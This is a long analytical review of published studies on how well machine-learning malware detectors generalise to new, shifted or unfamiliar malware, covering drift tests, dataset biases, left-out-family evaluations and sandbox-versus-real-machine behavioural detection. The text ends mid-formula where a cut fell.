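A model that goes more than ten years without an update is an extreme case. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) tested detectors that were updated every month. Their evaluation framework, AURORA, also measures how well a detector's stated confidence predicts its mistakes. They trained ten detectors on 67,953 apps from 2021 and gave each one 400 new labels a month, enough for about 12% of the apps that arrived. The results cover July 2022 to December 2024.

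The best detector had a mean F1 score of 43.5%. All ten detectors got worse despite the updates, losing 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points of F1 per month, or roughly 23 to 47 points over the whole period.

Five of the methods did much better on three older datasets with the same number of labels. The highest mean F1 scores there were between 84.5% and 92.9%, and performance stayed nearly level or rose. HCC scored 84.5% on the apps from 2020 and 2021 that Liu and colleagues had used, while a version of it scored 39.1% on the newer dataset. Duplicates explain some of this difference, since removing them had lowered HCC's score on the older apps to 73.7%. The rest could be because Android malware has become harder to recognise, but the datasets also differ in how their makers chose and labelled the apps.

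### What a fall or a stable score can mean

In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) investigated how much such choices matter by comparing two of the older datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent. Both datasets follow the TESSERACT rules and cover 2014 to 2018, but all five detectors in the study scored higher on APIGraph.

One difference between the datasets was family overlap, which Chow and colleagues define as the share of test malware whose family already occurs in the training data. New families steadily replaced old ones in Transcendent, while APIGraph showed no clear trend. A detector's score can therefore stay stable for four years because the same families keep appearing, so a stable score is little evidence of how the detector would handle a new family.

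The date on an app can be misleading too. Transcendent uses the date inside the app's code, which the app's author can change. Old malware also returns, and industry partners told the researchers that they still see it years after it first appeared. When Chow and colleagues drew new samples for 2014 to 2018 from AndroZoo's 2025 contents, the family overlap for the last two years was higher than in samples from the archive's 2019 contents. Collecting the apps later therefore made the test easier, even though it covered the same years.

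Labels have a similar effect. APIGraph counts an app as malicious only if at least 15 antivirus products flag it, so it leaves out less obvious malware. When the researchers rebuilt the dataset with a threshold of two, HCC's AUT fell from 0.84 to 0.77 over the full test period, and from 0.84 to 0.68 over the last 18 months. A strict threshold can evidently raise the score and hide drift. The apps in Herzog and colleagues' main test come from Hypercube, a dataset that Chow's group designed with the lower threshold, so the low scores in that test partly reflect malware that is harder to detect or less certain to be malicious. But the threshold is the same throughout the test, so it cannot by itself explain why the detectors kept getting worse.

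Recent files are also harder to label correctly. Antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, according to earlier work that Pendlebury and colleagues cite. *LAMDA* came out in May 2025 and includes apps from 2024 and 2025, so some labels for the newest apps may still have been wrong.

A detector's score depends partly on which years the test happens to use. Chow and colleagues trained each detector on one year of the Transcendent dataset and tested it on the next. MalScan, a random forest that uses the structure of an app's function calls, had an AUT of 0.42 when trained on 2015 and 0.83 when trained on 2017. Drebin beat it in three of the four pairs of years and lost in the fourth. The researchers recommend averaging results over several pairs and reporting the spread. Of the 42 Android datasets they surveyed, 40 violated at least three of their five recommendations.

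A model with a low F1 score after a few years may still have useful information about the new malware. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained MaMaDroid on the same period but with fewer benign apps, so that half of the training apps were malicious. Its AUT on the later apps rose from 0.20 to 0.60 for recall and from 0.32 to 0.53 for F1, but precision fell from 0.77 to 0.50 and false alarms increased from 274 to 4,160. The first version had evidently flagged too few apps, which looked like pure ageing when the apps were split by date.

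### When the source changes

Chow and colleagues' experiment with app markets suggests that detectors can do poorly on files from their own period when the files come from a different source, and that date is therefore not the main obstacle. They collected 30,000 apps from Google Play and 30,000 from other markets, half of each malicious, and did not separate them by date. Drebin, one of five detectors tested, had an F1 score of 0.78 when it was trained and tested on Google Play apps. The same kind of model scored 0.27 on apps from the other markets. The other four detectors lost a similar or larger share of their original scores.

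The researchers then took benign apps from one source and malware from the other, and Drebin's score rose to 0.90. When they swapped the two sources in the test set, the score fell to 0.08, so the model had mainly learned to recognise where an app came from. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes the same problem. In its tests, two detectors performed significantly worse once all the apps came from Google Play.

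Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues at the Polytechnic of Porto ran a similar test for Windows in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026). They trained one set of static detectors on two public datasets, EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, whose newest files date from September 2020. They trained a second set on the same data plus ERMDS, a 2022 dataset that includes many obfuscated files (files altered to make their contents harder to analyse). They then tested both sets of detectors on other collections.

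The table gives the recall of their LightGBM models with 384 features, at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Test files | Date | Trained without ERMDS | Trained with ERMDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back part of the training datasets | As in training | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| TRITIUM, malware from circulation | 2022 | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| INFERNO, malware from security testers' tools | Not given | 86.5% | 86.2% |
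| SOREL-20M, test portion | 2019 or earlier | 35.5% | 6.0% |
| ERMDS, obfuscated files | 2022 | 9.4% | Part of training |

The dates of the datasets cast doubt on Vieira and colleagues' view that changes over time partly explain the poor results. The first model did almost as well on TRITIUM, which is newer than all of its training data, as on held-back files from its own datasets, but it failed on SOREL-20M, which is no newer than that data. The way the makers of SOREL-20M selected, labelled or processed their files must have mattered more than the files' age. The choice of model also mattered, though even the best model trained without ERMDS caught only 54.6% of the malware in SOREL-20M.

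The good result on TRITIUM is consistent with the SE Labs test, in which a Windows model from 2015 stopped nearly all malware from attacks about two years later. Vieira and colleagues do not report how many of the TRITIUM files belong to families in the training data, and the SE Labs test has the same weakness.

The model that had not trained on ERMDS had an AUC of 0.55 on it, barely better than guessing. TRITIUM is from the same year, so obfuscation is a more likely reason for the low score than date, although the source of the files may again have contributed.

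Training on ERMDS appears to have solved this problem, but the evidence is indirect because the only result the researchers report after this training is the 96.9% for a test set that mixes obfuscated files with the others. If that test set had the same composition as the three datasets together, the model must have caught at least about half of the obfuscated malware, compared with 9.4% before.

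However, recall on SOREL-20M dropped from 35.5% to 6.0%, and the best result of any model trained with ERMDS was 25.4%. Adding unusual files to the training data made the models better at handling files of that kind but worse on another collection. If the models had learned general traits of malicious programs, more varied examples should have helped them, or at least not hurt them so much.

### What retraining restores

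In practice vendors update their models. Pendlebury and colleagues measured how much this helps Drebin and MaMaDroid. Each month, they added the correct labels to the apps each detector was least certain about and retrained it with them. The scores are AUT for F1 over the 24 test months.

| Share of apps labelled each month | Apps labelled in total | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
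| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The first few hundred labels helped most. Labelling 1% of the apps, or about 30 a month, gave Drebin more than half the improvement it got from labelling all of them. The researchers cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand, so this workload is realistic.

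These gains are useful to customers, but they don't show that the models generalise better. A model retrained every month only has to recognise malware that has appeared since the previous month. It may already have been trained on the first variants of a new family, and its detections of later variants then count towards its score. A signature database with monthly updates would improve for the same reason.

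Liu and colleagues' results allow a partial check, because they measured HCC at several levels of labelling with duplicates removed. HCC missed 56% of the remaining malware with 50 labels a month and 36% with 400, so the extra labels helped with more than exact copies. But they removed only apps whose features were identical to those of a training app, so a variant that differed in a single feature stayed in the test. The improvement could still come largely from close relatives of training apps.

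Selective labelling also depends on detectors being uncertain about the apps they misclassify. In Herzog and colleagues' tests, the 400 apps each detector was least certain about each month included no more than 31% of its mistakes, compared with about 12% for a random choice. Most of the errors were therefore on apps that the detectors classified with more confidence, which were never sent for labelling. One method, CADE, which flags apps unlike its training data, misclassified 16.8% of the 1% of apps it rated most familiar, about twice the typical error rate for all apps. Some new malware evidently resembles harmless apps so closely that detectors classify it as harmless with high confidence.

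## Tests on left-out families and on files that signatures missed

Splitting files by date keeps later malware out of the training data, but earlier variants of the same malware stay in. Researchers can exclude familiar malware from a test more directly by leaving a whole family out of training and testing the model on that family, or by testing it only on files that signatures or antivirus products failed to catch. A left-out family may still match an old signature if it contains code copied from another family, and a file that no signature matched may have thousands of relatives in the training data.

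When a family is left out, no file in the test may belong to a family that occurs in training. Researchers rely on family names to check this, but antivirus companies disagree about those names. If one family goes by two names, some of its variants can stay in the training data unnoticed. The training data may also contain malware from other families that is newer than the test files, and a detector in real use could not have learned from that newer malware.

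### Recognising behaviours in a new family

The Sandia group behind *Mind the Gap* tested a model on left-out families in *MalGen* (Smith, Carbajal and colleagues, 2022), a report unrelated to the later *MalGEN*. Every file in the experiment was malicious, and the model had to identify which behaviours the malware had, such as injecting code into other programs or disabling security tools, rather than tell malicious files from benign ones.

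The researchers used seven malware families from Microsoft's 2015 public competition. They read published analyses of each family, recorded which of 56 behaviours it showed, and labelled every file in the family with those behaviours. Their model was MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. It had already been trained on the EMBER collection to detect malware, and they retrained its last two layers for the new task.

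The model's accuracy across all behaviours was 80% with a random split. It fell to 68% when the researchers left the tested family out of training, and adding synthetic training data raised it only to 70%.

Plain accuracy overstates performance here, because a model can score well by reporting few behaviours if most are absent. The detailed results therefore also include balanced accuracy, the average of recall (the share of present behaviours that the model reports) and specificity (the share of absent behaviours that it leaves out). Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

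| Training data | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, all families | 73.0% | 89.9% | 81.4% |
| Tested family left out | 40.1% | 81.0% | 60.5% |
| Left out, with extra copies of files from small families | 47.8% | 79.8% | 63.8% |
| Left out, with synthetic files from a generative model | 45.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |

(One table in the report gives 84.5% for the first balanced accuracy, but the average of the recall and specificity is 81.4%.)

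Copying existing files helped as much as generating new ones, so the small improvement probably came from giving each family equal weight rather than from new information. In another experiment in the same report, the researchers compared the model with a rule that ignored the file and reported whichever behaviours most of the training files had. The rule was more accurate than MalConv on left-out families.

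The labels explain much of these poor results. Because all files in a family are labelled with the same list of behaviours, a model tested on a random split only has to recognise the family and repeat its list. That is easy, since other researchers had identified the families in this collection with 98% accuracy. When a family is left out, the model can't do this for that family, and has to learn 56 behaviours from only six others. If two behaviours occur in exactly the same training families, nothing in the training data distinguishes them. Smith and colleagues wonder whether the model learns "anything semantically meaningful beyond a signature that correlates with the behavior", but it had little chance to do so with these labels.

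A repeat of the test used 1,049 files from 238 families in Malpedia, a curated malware collection, with each file labelled separately by an automated tool. Balanced accuracy fell only from 55.8% to 51.9%, but 55.8% was already close to guessing. For the 88 families with just one file, a random split is also a left-out-family test, because no other file from the family can be in the training data.

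The group also measured how unusual the left-out families were. A clustering algorithm treated 94% to 100% of their files as outliers, compared with about 40% of the training files in most runs. Much of this difference is due to the files being new, whatever their family, because the algorithm also treated 72% of the test files as outliers when the researchers split the data at random and every family was in the training set.

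The study gives good reason to distrust a detector's description of what unfamiliar malware does. It does not show how often a detector would miss that malware, because a model can correctly flag a password stealer as malicious without identifying what it does.

### Flagging malware from new families

To detect new malware, a model has to distinguish malicious programs from benign ones. Dambra and colleagues' static detector caught 81.5% of malware from 1,500 new families, but their test included no unfamiliar benign programs. *VOLTRON* (2025) tested a graph-based Android detector on malware families that were absent from its training data. The detector caught 95.2% of the malware from these families, with a false positive rate of 2.7%.

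It missed seven of the 54 test families completely. Its average recall per family was therefore at most 47/54, or 87%, so the 95.2% must be an average over files, and the seven families made up at most 4.8% of those files. Four of the seven, including ClickFraud and Downloader, behave in ways that are neither clearly benign nor clearly malicious, according to the researchers. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) treated each of 16 ransomware families in turn as unseen and also found that detection varied substantially between them.

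*VOLTRON* also compared its detector with MaMaDroid, which caught 89.1% of the malware from new families. In the *TESSERACT* experiments, MaMaDroid missed about 80% of the malware from the two years after its training data. New families may therefore hinder detection less than the general change in apps over several years. This evidence is weak, because the studies used different data and MaMaDroid's recall depends heavily on the share of malware in its training set.

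The maker of a detector often has a few files from a new malware family soon after the family appears. In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) tested this situation on 57 Windows families, each with at least 100 files in the public BODMAS dataset. For each family in turn, Rullo set aside the ten newest files for testing and trained MalConv on the five files that came just before them. The training data also included benign programs and an average of about 44,500 malicious files, nearly all from the other families.

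The model caught 510 of 570 test files, or 89.5%, with a false positive rate below 1%. It caught all ten files in 34 of the 57 families and missed between one and nine in each of the other 23. It did very poorly on some families, such as Vflooder, where it caught one file out of ten.

Rullo interprets the results as evidence that generalisation between families is inconsistent. But the training data included five files from the target family, which makes it difficult to tell what the model learned from other families. A model trained without those five files would have provided a comparison. The five files were also the closest in time to the ten test files, and Rullo does not describe removing near-duplicates, so a signature based on the same five files might have caught many of the ten as well. A model that learns patterns specific to each family could therefore achieve high recall in this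 test, although it would need to learn them from very few examples.

Rullo then retrained the model's last layer with 50 synthetic examples per family, for the 23 families with at least one missed file. These examples were points in the model's internal representation of files, placed near those of benign software, rather than actual programs. The number of detected files rose by 48, to 558 of 570, but the false positive rate rose to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. Lowering the original model's threshold would also have caught more malware and raised more false alarms. Without a comparison at equal false positive rates, the extra detections don't show that the retrained model was better at telling malicious files from benign ones.

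High scores on unseen families can also come from tests that involve naming a malware family rather than detecting malware. In *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis*, Deshagouni, Akther and colleagues (2026) turned each file into an image, with one grey pixel per byte, and trained a network to place images of related malware close together. For 73.1% of files from 17 families absent from training, the closest match in a gallery of labelled images belonged to the right family. The gallery included examples of those families, so the network had to recognise a resemblance, not judge whether an unfamiliar program was malicious.

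### What ROC AUC and PR AUC measure

The largest public test on new families and missed files uses two summary measures, which can give very different impressions of the same detector. Each measure combines the results at every possible alarm threshold into one number. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also raises the false positive rate.

A ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate. The area under it, ROC AUC, is the probability that a random malicious file scores above a random benign one. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it, PR AUC, is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1 on both measures. Random scores give a ROC AUC of 0.5 and a PR AUC equal to the share of malware in the test.

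PR AUC depends on that share because precision does. If π is the share, R is recall and F is the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

A detector with a recall of 94.5% and a false positive rate of 1% therefore has a precision of 99% if half the files are malicious, but only about 46% if 0.9% of them are malicious. Its ROC AUC would be the same in both tests, while its PR AUC would be lower in the second.

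PR AUC scores can't be compared across tests with different shares of malware without adjusting for the difference. ROC AUC scores can, but ROC AUC gives weight to thresholds that produce far more false alarms than any customer would accept, so a score of 0.95 is less impressive than it sounds.

### How EMBER2024 separates new from familiar malware

Joyce and colleagues collected the files in EMBER2024 over 64 weeks, from 24 September 2023 to 14 December 2024. Each day they looked for files submitted to VirusTotal for the first time. They retrieved the antivirus verdicts within 24 hours and again at least 90 days later. They also made sure that every apparently benign file had a new scan at least 30 days after its first submission.

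Joyce and colleagues counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it in the latest scan, and as benign if none did. They discarded everything in between. They drew 25,250 malicious and 25,250 benign files at random from each week, with a fixed number for each of six formats: 32-bit Windows programs, 64-bit Windows programs, .NET programs (which run on a Microsoft software platform), Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents.

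To find near-duplicates they used TLSH, a hash that, unlike SHA-256, gives similar files similar values. They discarded any file whose TLSH value was within a distance of 30 from that of a file already chosen from the same week. Because they compared files only within the same week, a test file from October 2024 can still have a near-duplicate in the training data.

The training set is the 2,626,000 files from the first 52 weeks, and the test set is the 606,000 files from the last 12. This split by date does not strictly separate old files from new ones, because a file can be first submitted to VirusTotal long after its release. *Trouble With Time* cites earlier research in which antivirus vendors sometimes had a file 100 days before VirusTotal did, a gap longer than the test period.

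Joyce and colleagues trained a LightGBM model and tested it on three groups of malicious files, each combined with the same 303,000 benign files.

| Malicious files in the test | Number | Share of all test files | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 75 families absent from training | 2,709 | 0.9% | Not given | 0.899 |
| Missed by every product at first | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.954 | 0.572 |

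(The text of the paper gives 0.995 for the first ROC AUC.)

### How much harder the new families were

A PR AUC of 0.90 is a good result when fewer than one file in 100 is malicious. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so it can average 90% only if it is still at least 50% when the model has caught about 80% of the malware. At that point, the model has flagged no more benign files than malicious ones, which means fewer than 2,709 of the 303,000 benign files. The model can therefore catch at least about 80% of the files from new families with a false positive rate below 0.9%. On the ordinary test set, it caught 94.5% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

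Like Dambra and colleagues' 81.5%, this result is evidence that detectors do more than memorise known families, although the 75 families may share code with older ones and nobody has measured how much. It is the stronger evidence of the two because the benign and malicious files in this test came from the same source and the same weeks.

Joyce and colleagues conclude that performance "clearly degrades" on new families. That is plausible, but the drop in PR AUC from 0.997 to 0.899 exaggerates the effect, because the share of malware also fell from 50% to 0.9%. With so little malware, the model could not have scored above about 0.97 even on ordinary malicious files, and its score may have been well below that. To catch more than 94.5% of them, it would have had to flag more than 3,000 benign files, which is more than the number of malicious files in the test. An easy control would be to combine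 2,709 malicious files drawn at random from the ordinary test set with the 303,000 benign files and recalculate the PR AUC, but the paper does not report one.

The missed files were harder to detect than the new families, with a PR AUC of 0.57 compared with 0.90. This gap understates the difference, because the missed files' share of the test was more than twice that of the new families, which should have raised their PR AUC.

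The ROC AUC of 0.954 means that, on average, 4.6% of the benign files scored higher than a missed file. That is almost 14,000 files, compared with roughly 900 to 1,500 for an ordinary malicious file. A threshold low enough to catch most of the missed files would produce too many false alarms for a commercial product.

Results for the missed files also varied by format. The table shows models that Joyce and colleagues trained separately for each one.

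| Format | Share of malware in the test | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 32-bit | 2% | 0.969 | 0.665 |
| Windows, 64-bit | 1% | 0.950 | 0.465 |
| .NET | 3% | 0.987 | 0.854 |
| Android | 1% | 0.910 | 0.237 |
| Linux | 11% | 0.931 | 0.601 |
| PDF | 12% | 0.907 | 0.784 |

Joyce and colleagues single out the Android files as especially difficult, but much of the gap in PR AUC between the Android and PDF models could come from the share of malware in each test, which was only 1% for Android and about 12% for PDF. The two models had nearly the same ROC AUC. The choice of model also mattered. A model trained on all six formats had a PR AUC of 0.764 on the same Android files, more than three times the Android model's, though its ROC AUC was lower. PR AUC depends strongly on how many benign files get the very highest scores, and the two models evidently differed in that number.

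### Why the missed files are a biased sample

All of the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal initially passed these 6,315 files, and many of those products use heuristics and learned models as well as signatures. Other learned detectors had therefore also missed this malware, and a new model with similar features is likely to struggle with it too. The PR AUC of 0.57 is a poor measure of how well learned detectors handle malware that merely lacks a signature, because EMBER2024 excludes from the missed set any file that a learned model on VirusTotal caught on the first day.

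Concept drift can't explain the low score either. *Trouble With Time* counts 4,868 Windows files in the missed set, and only 605 of them appeared after the training period ended. The model was trained on files from the same weeks as the other 88%, and often on files from later weeks.

The labels affect the missed set in the opposite direction. The collection leaves out malware that only one to four products recognised by the time of the later scan. Malware that no product recognised counts as benign, so if the model correctly flags such a file, the evaluation records a false alarm. The set therefore contains malware that was hard to detect on the first day but that the industry identified within months, while the hardest cases are missing or mislabelled.

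Even a few wrong labels could matter in such a test. Nobody knows how many of the 303,000 files labelled benign are really malicious, but if 0.5% were, that would be about 1,500 files, almost a quarter as many as in the missed set. A good detector would give many of them high scores, which would lower its measured precision.

The new families also depend on later verdicts, because Joyce and colleagues derived family names from the names that antivirus products gave each file. The test leaves out small families and files without a family name (16% of the malware in the training and test sets). It may also include old families. A family that circulated in 2021 and returned in October 2024 would be new to the model but not to the vendors.

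Hard subsets are still useful for comparing detectors, even if they don't represent the malware that customers meet. In *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) note that a 0.1% change in accuracy matters to a company whose model runs on hundreds of millions of machines. Academic datasets of about ten thousand files are too small to reveal such differences. They propose harder splits between training and test data, which make it easier to tell good detectors from mediocre ones.

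### Training only on what the rules missed

To measure what a model adds to signatures, researchers have to remove the files that signatures match but keep those that only learned models catch. Ponte and colleagues did this with their 2,700 public YARA rules, which caught 24% of the malware in their main collection and 34% of that from April 2022.

The researchers trained two types of model, a support vector machine (which looks for a boundary between malicious and harmless files) and a set of boosted decision trees. They trained one version of each on all the training files and another on a filtered set, which left out known Windows system files and every file that a rule had matched, including 16,329 malicious ones. In the tests, the full models worked alone, while the filtered models judged only the files that no rule had matched, as they would in a product.

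At a false positive rate of 1%, the rules and the filtered decision trees together did about as well as the full model on files from the main collection, and better on the April files. The support vector machine gave similar results at a slightly higher false positive rate. Removing almost a quarter of the malware from training therefore hardly affected the combined system's performance.

This is not a comparison of two models on the same files, because the rules contributed their own detections. If r is the filtered model's recall on malware that no rule matched, then for the April files

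recall of the whole system = 34% + 66% × r

For example, a system with 95% recall would need a model that caught about 92% of the unmatched malware. Ponte and colleagues plot the whole system's recall but do not report r separately.

The false alarms suggest that r was high relative to the full model's performance. The rules alone wrongly flagged 89 of the 10,000 benign files in the April set. A false positive rate of 1% allows 100 false alarms, so the filtered model could add only about 11, while the full model could produce all 100. The filtered model still caught enough of the remaining malware for the combined system to outperform the full model, so most of the unmatched malware must have been fairly easy to tell from the benign files in this collection.

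The result counts against the idea that a model depends on the files that signatures cover, since removing them from training should then have made it much worse. But the experiment does not test whether the model can recognise new families. About three quarters of the malware stayed in the training data, and an unmatched test file may have had many unmatched relatives there. The experiment also used only public rules, and commercial vendors may have had signatures for many of the unmatched files.

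The 2025 paper does not say whether the rules are older than the malware they matched. In a later study, *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, the same group (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) collected rules from largely the same public sources in April 2025, three years after the newest malware in the earlier test appeared. If the earlier study's rules were of similar age, analysts had plenty of time to study the files that the rules matched. The 34% would then measure how much of the test's April malware analysts eventually covered.

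Late rules are less of a problem for the experiment on training data. They remove malware that had no signature when it appeared but received one afterwards, so the remaining files are ones that even later public rules did not match.

The later study also kept only the 236 rules that raised no false alarms on its training data. Using these rules and a list of known Windows files, the researchers cut the training set from 100,212 files to 79,319. The list accounted for 2,648 of the removed files, so the rules must have matched about 18,200 malicious files, or 26% of the malware. This is about the same share as the 2,700 rules matched in the first study. Training on the smaller set again reduced detection only marginally.

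Researchers could repeat the experiment with rules that predate the malware, because several of the rule collections are on GitHub, which keeps earlier versions of files. They could run the rules as they stood at the end of 2021 on the malware from April 2022. The share matched would show how well signatures detect later malware. The model's recall on the rest, excluding families in the training data, would show how much a learned detector adds.

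## Detectors that watch programs run

Malware authors can change a file's contents without changing what the program does, so behaviour should be a more stable basis for detection. *SA-DRL* (2026) argues that ransomware, however it is packed, must eventually find, open, encrypt and delete files, and that a detector can observe those actions. *Malware Detection based on API Calls* (2026) likewise presents behaviour as a more robust basis than signatures for detecting new malware.

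The argument holds only if the malicious actions happen during the run that the detector observes, and if harmless programs rarely do the same things. A backup program, for example, also reads and rewrites thousands of files. Ponte and colleagues note that benign and malicious programs may behave alike for different purposes, and that dynamic analysis on its own often does worse than static analysis. The argument also applies only to new programs that do familiar kinds of harm, so it is no reason to expect a detector to recognise a kind of harm that no earlier malware did.

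### How a run becomes model input

On Windows, programs open files or contact other computers by calling functions that the system provides. A sandbox, or monitoring software on a user's machine, records these calls, and the record of one run is called a trace. In *Demystifying Feature Engineering in Malware Analysis of API Call Sequences*, Qu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show a trace entry from a program looking up a Windows function for creating encryption keys. The entry contains the call's name, the library and function requested, and the function's memory address. Their models use the first 1,024 calls of each run, with function names, text such as file paths, whole numbers and memory addresses all converted into numerical inputs.

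Andam, Grant and Kaabouch (2026) condense the trace further in *What Malware Actually Does*. They turn each run into a graph of processes, files, registry keys, network addresses and functions, with links that show, for example, which process wrote to which file. They then reduce the graph to 55 numbers, mostly counts. Dambra and colleagues, by contrast, use about 90,000 run-time features, of which 60,555 describe file activity and 28,198 describe processes. Most of these features presumably stand for particular names or paths, since there are far fewer kinds of action.

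If a malware family always creates a file with the same name or path, a model can learn that name or path as a signature and ignore everything else the program does. Qu and colleagues found that words from registry paths, such as "software" and "microsoft", were among the strongest influences on their model's decisions about benign programs. They also conclude that models rely on memory addresses, which change from run to run, but their evidence for this is weaker. The influential words include "functionaddress", which is only the label of an entry in the trace and is the same in every run.

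Some traces also include the results of hand-written rules. The features in *MLRan* (2025), a ransomware dataset, include the sandbox's alerts for predefined suspicious behaviour. If a model uses these alerts, part of its recall may come from the hand-written rules.

Detectors can also use counts, which cannot store names. Andam and colleagues' model was 94.4% accurate on a random split, and a version with only five counts (how many processes, files, registry keys, network addresses and functions appeared) still reached 91.3%. However, all the malware came from one public collection and the benign programs from four other sources, so the researchers warn that some of the difference between the two groups may reflect where the files came from. The full model also wrongly flagged 16 of 109 benign programs.

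Only 1,793 of their 6,835 malicious files did enough in the sandbox to produce a usable graph, so the rest never reached the model. The model caught 98% of the malicious files in its test, but a product that let every file without a usable graph through would catch only about 26% of all the malware submitted. *Trident* (2026) describes the same problem with a set of behavioural rules. In every sandbox, the malware that the rules missed had much shorter reports than the malware they caught.

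### Recordings from customers' machines

A sandbox is also a poor copy of a user's computer, which has different programs installed and a person clicking on things. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, measured how much this matters. They used about a million traces that an antivirus company recorded on customers' Windows machines in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The traces came from about 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs.

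The company recorded only programs that its lists, signatures and static models had failed to classify, so each malicious program had got past them and infected a real machine. This makes the collection much closer to naive samples than a public archive is, although many of the programs belonged to already well-known families such as Emotet.

For comparison, the researchers collected traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs from two commercial sandboxes, run by the Chinese company Tencent and by VirusTotal. They discarded traces recorded more than six months after a program first appeared, because malware often stops working once its servers are gone.

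The three sources recorded different kinds of action, so Kaya and colleagues kept only those common to all three: creating files, creating or deleting registry keys, starting processes, inserting code into other processes, and creating mutexes (markers that programs use to coordinate). They split file paths into parts and kept the 10,000 most frequent. The simplest of their three neural networks counts pairs of neighbouring parts, so the path a/b/c.jpg becomes "a/b", "b/c" and "c.jpg". The other two process the trace as text.

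The researchers put programs first seen before 1 April 2018 in the training set and later ones in the test set. They counted a program as malicious if more than five products on VirusTotal flagged it, and used verdicts from 2022 for the test programs. Because some programs had run on hundreds of machines, they randomly drew one trace per program from its first 24 hours and averaged the results of 100 such draws.

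The table gives recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Training traces | Test traces | Pair-count model | Other two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent sandbox | Tencent sandbox | 95.0% | 93.2–94.2% |
| VirusTotal sandbox | VirusTotal sandbox | 92.6% | 90.8–91.4% |
| Tencent sandbox | VirusTotal sandbox | 70.4% | 61.2–64.3% |
| VirusTotal sandbox | Tencent sandbox | 48.5% | 31.8–32.7% |
| Tencent sandbox | Customers' machines | 16.7% | 8.3–10.2% |
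| VirusTotal sandbox | Customers' machines | 17.3% | 10.9–13.1% |
| Customers' machines | Customers' machines | 49.5% | 42.8–43.5% |

Training on both sandboxes together raised recall on customers' machines only to 17.5%.

Even these figures are somewhat too high, because Kaya and colleagues trained many versions of each model and averaged the scores of the 20 that did best on the test itself. They did this because the customer test set had only about 400 malicious programs, too few to set some aside for choosing among models. A developer with access to only the Tencent sandbox would have to choose versions by their results there, and the versions chosen that way caught 11.2% of the malware on customers' machines instead of 16.7%.

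### Harder programs and different machines

Part of the drop occurred because the customer collection contained harder malware. The company's static layers had already removed the easy cases. Almost 24% of its malicious test programs belonged to no named family, compared with 5% in the sandbox collection. When the researchers resampled the Tencent test malware to match the customers' mix of families, recall fell from 93.2% to 63.2%, even though the training and test traces still came from the same sandbox.

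Discarding the files on which antivirus products disagree would have inflated the results here too. Of the customer test programs, 27.7% were flagged by between one and 19 products. Excluding them would have raised the recall of the model trained on customers' traces from 49.5% to 66.9%.

The benign programs were also harder to classify. Nearly 8% of them came from Microsoft, and almost all of those were updates for Windows Defender, which make sensitive changes to the system. When these updates were the only benign files in the test, the AUC of the model trained on customers' traces fell from 0.875 to 0.626.

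The rest of the gap comes largely from differences between machines. Kaya and colleagues compared traces by how well they compress together, on a scale where almost identical traces score near 0 and unrelated ones near 1. For the WannaCry ransomware, the average distance was 0.16 between two traces from the Tencent sandbox, 0.44 between two from customers' machines, and 0.67 between a sandbox trace and a customer trace. For programs from Opera, the browser maker, the same three averages were 0.05, 0.69 and 0.70. A model trained in one sandbox therefore learns from many nearly identical traces of each group of programs.

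The detector also learns which software the sandbox has installed. In the Tencent sandbox, 9% of the training programs interacted with Sogou Explorer, a Chinese web browser, and all of them were malicious. Most belonged to families that attach their code to other programs, and the browser was probably installed for them to infect. On customers' machines, only 0.2% of programs interacted with it, and none were malicious. A model that associates Sogou with malware has learned to detect a real malicious action, but it recognises that action only by the name of the infected program. The researchers found more than 100 such artefacts. Spotify and Python had the same role in the VirusTotal sandbox.

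More detailed traces made this problem worse. When Kaya and colleagues gave the pair-count model more kinds of action and 25,000 path parts instead of 10,000, its recall rose from 95.0% to 97.8% within the Tencent sandbox but fell from 60.7% to 53.4% in the VirusTotal sandbox.

Trace length was also misleading. Very short traces in the sandbox usually came from malware, so the model gave them high scores, but on customers' machines they were no more likely to be malicious than longer ones. The researchers attribute this to malware that does little in a sandbox. Their evidence for this is thin. On customers' machines, the model's recall was only slightly lower for these families (20.4%) than for the others (23.3%), and the two groups had only 49 and 120 programs.

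It is hard to say exactly how much of the gap each cause explains. After the researchers matched the malware families, recall was still 63.2% in the sandbox and 16.7% on customers' machines. They attribute the remaining gap to differences in behaviour between machines. But they did not match the benign programs, so difficult ones such as the Defender updates probably account for some of it.

### How much the remedies recover

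The first remedy for the model trained in a sandbox was to match the proportions of malware families in its training set to those on customers' machines. Giving every family equal weight, which needs no customer data, lowered recall slightly, to 15.9%.

For the model trained on customers' traces, the researchers replaced the labels 0 (benign) and 1 (malicious) with values in between. If d products flagged a program, its label was

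y = min[(d / 20)^0.75, 1]

so five detections gave a label of about 0.35 rather than a firm verdict. This discourages the model from becoming overconfident about doubtful cases.

They then trained both models to represent two traces of the same program in a similar way, by minimising

classification error − α × average similarity of the paired traces

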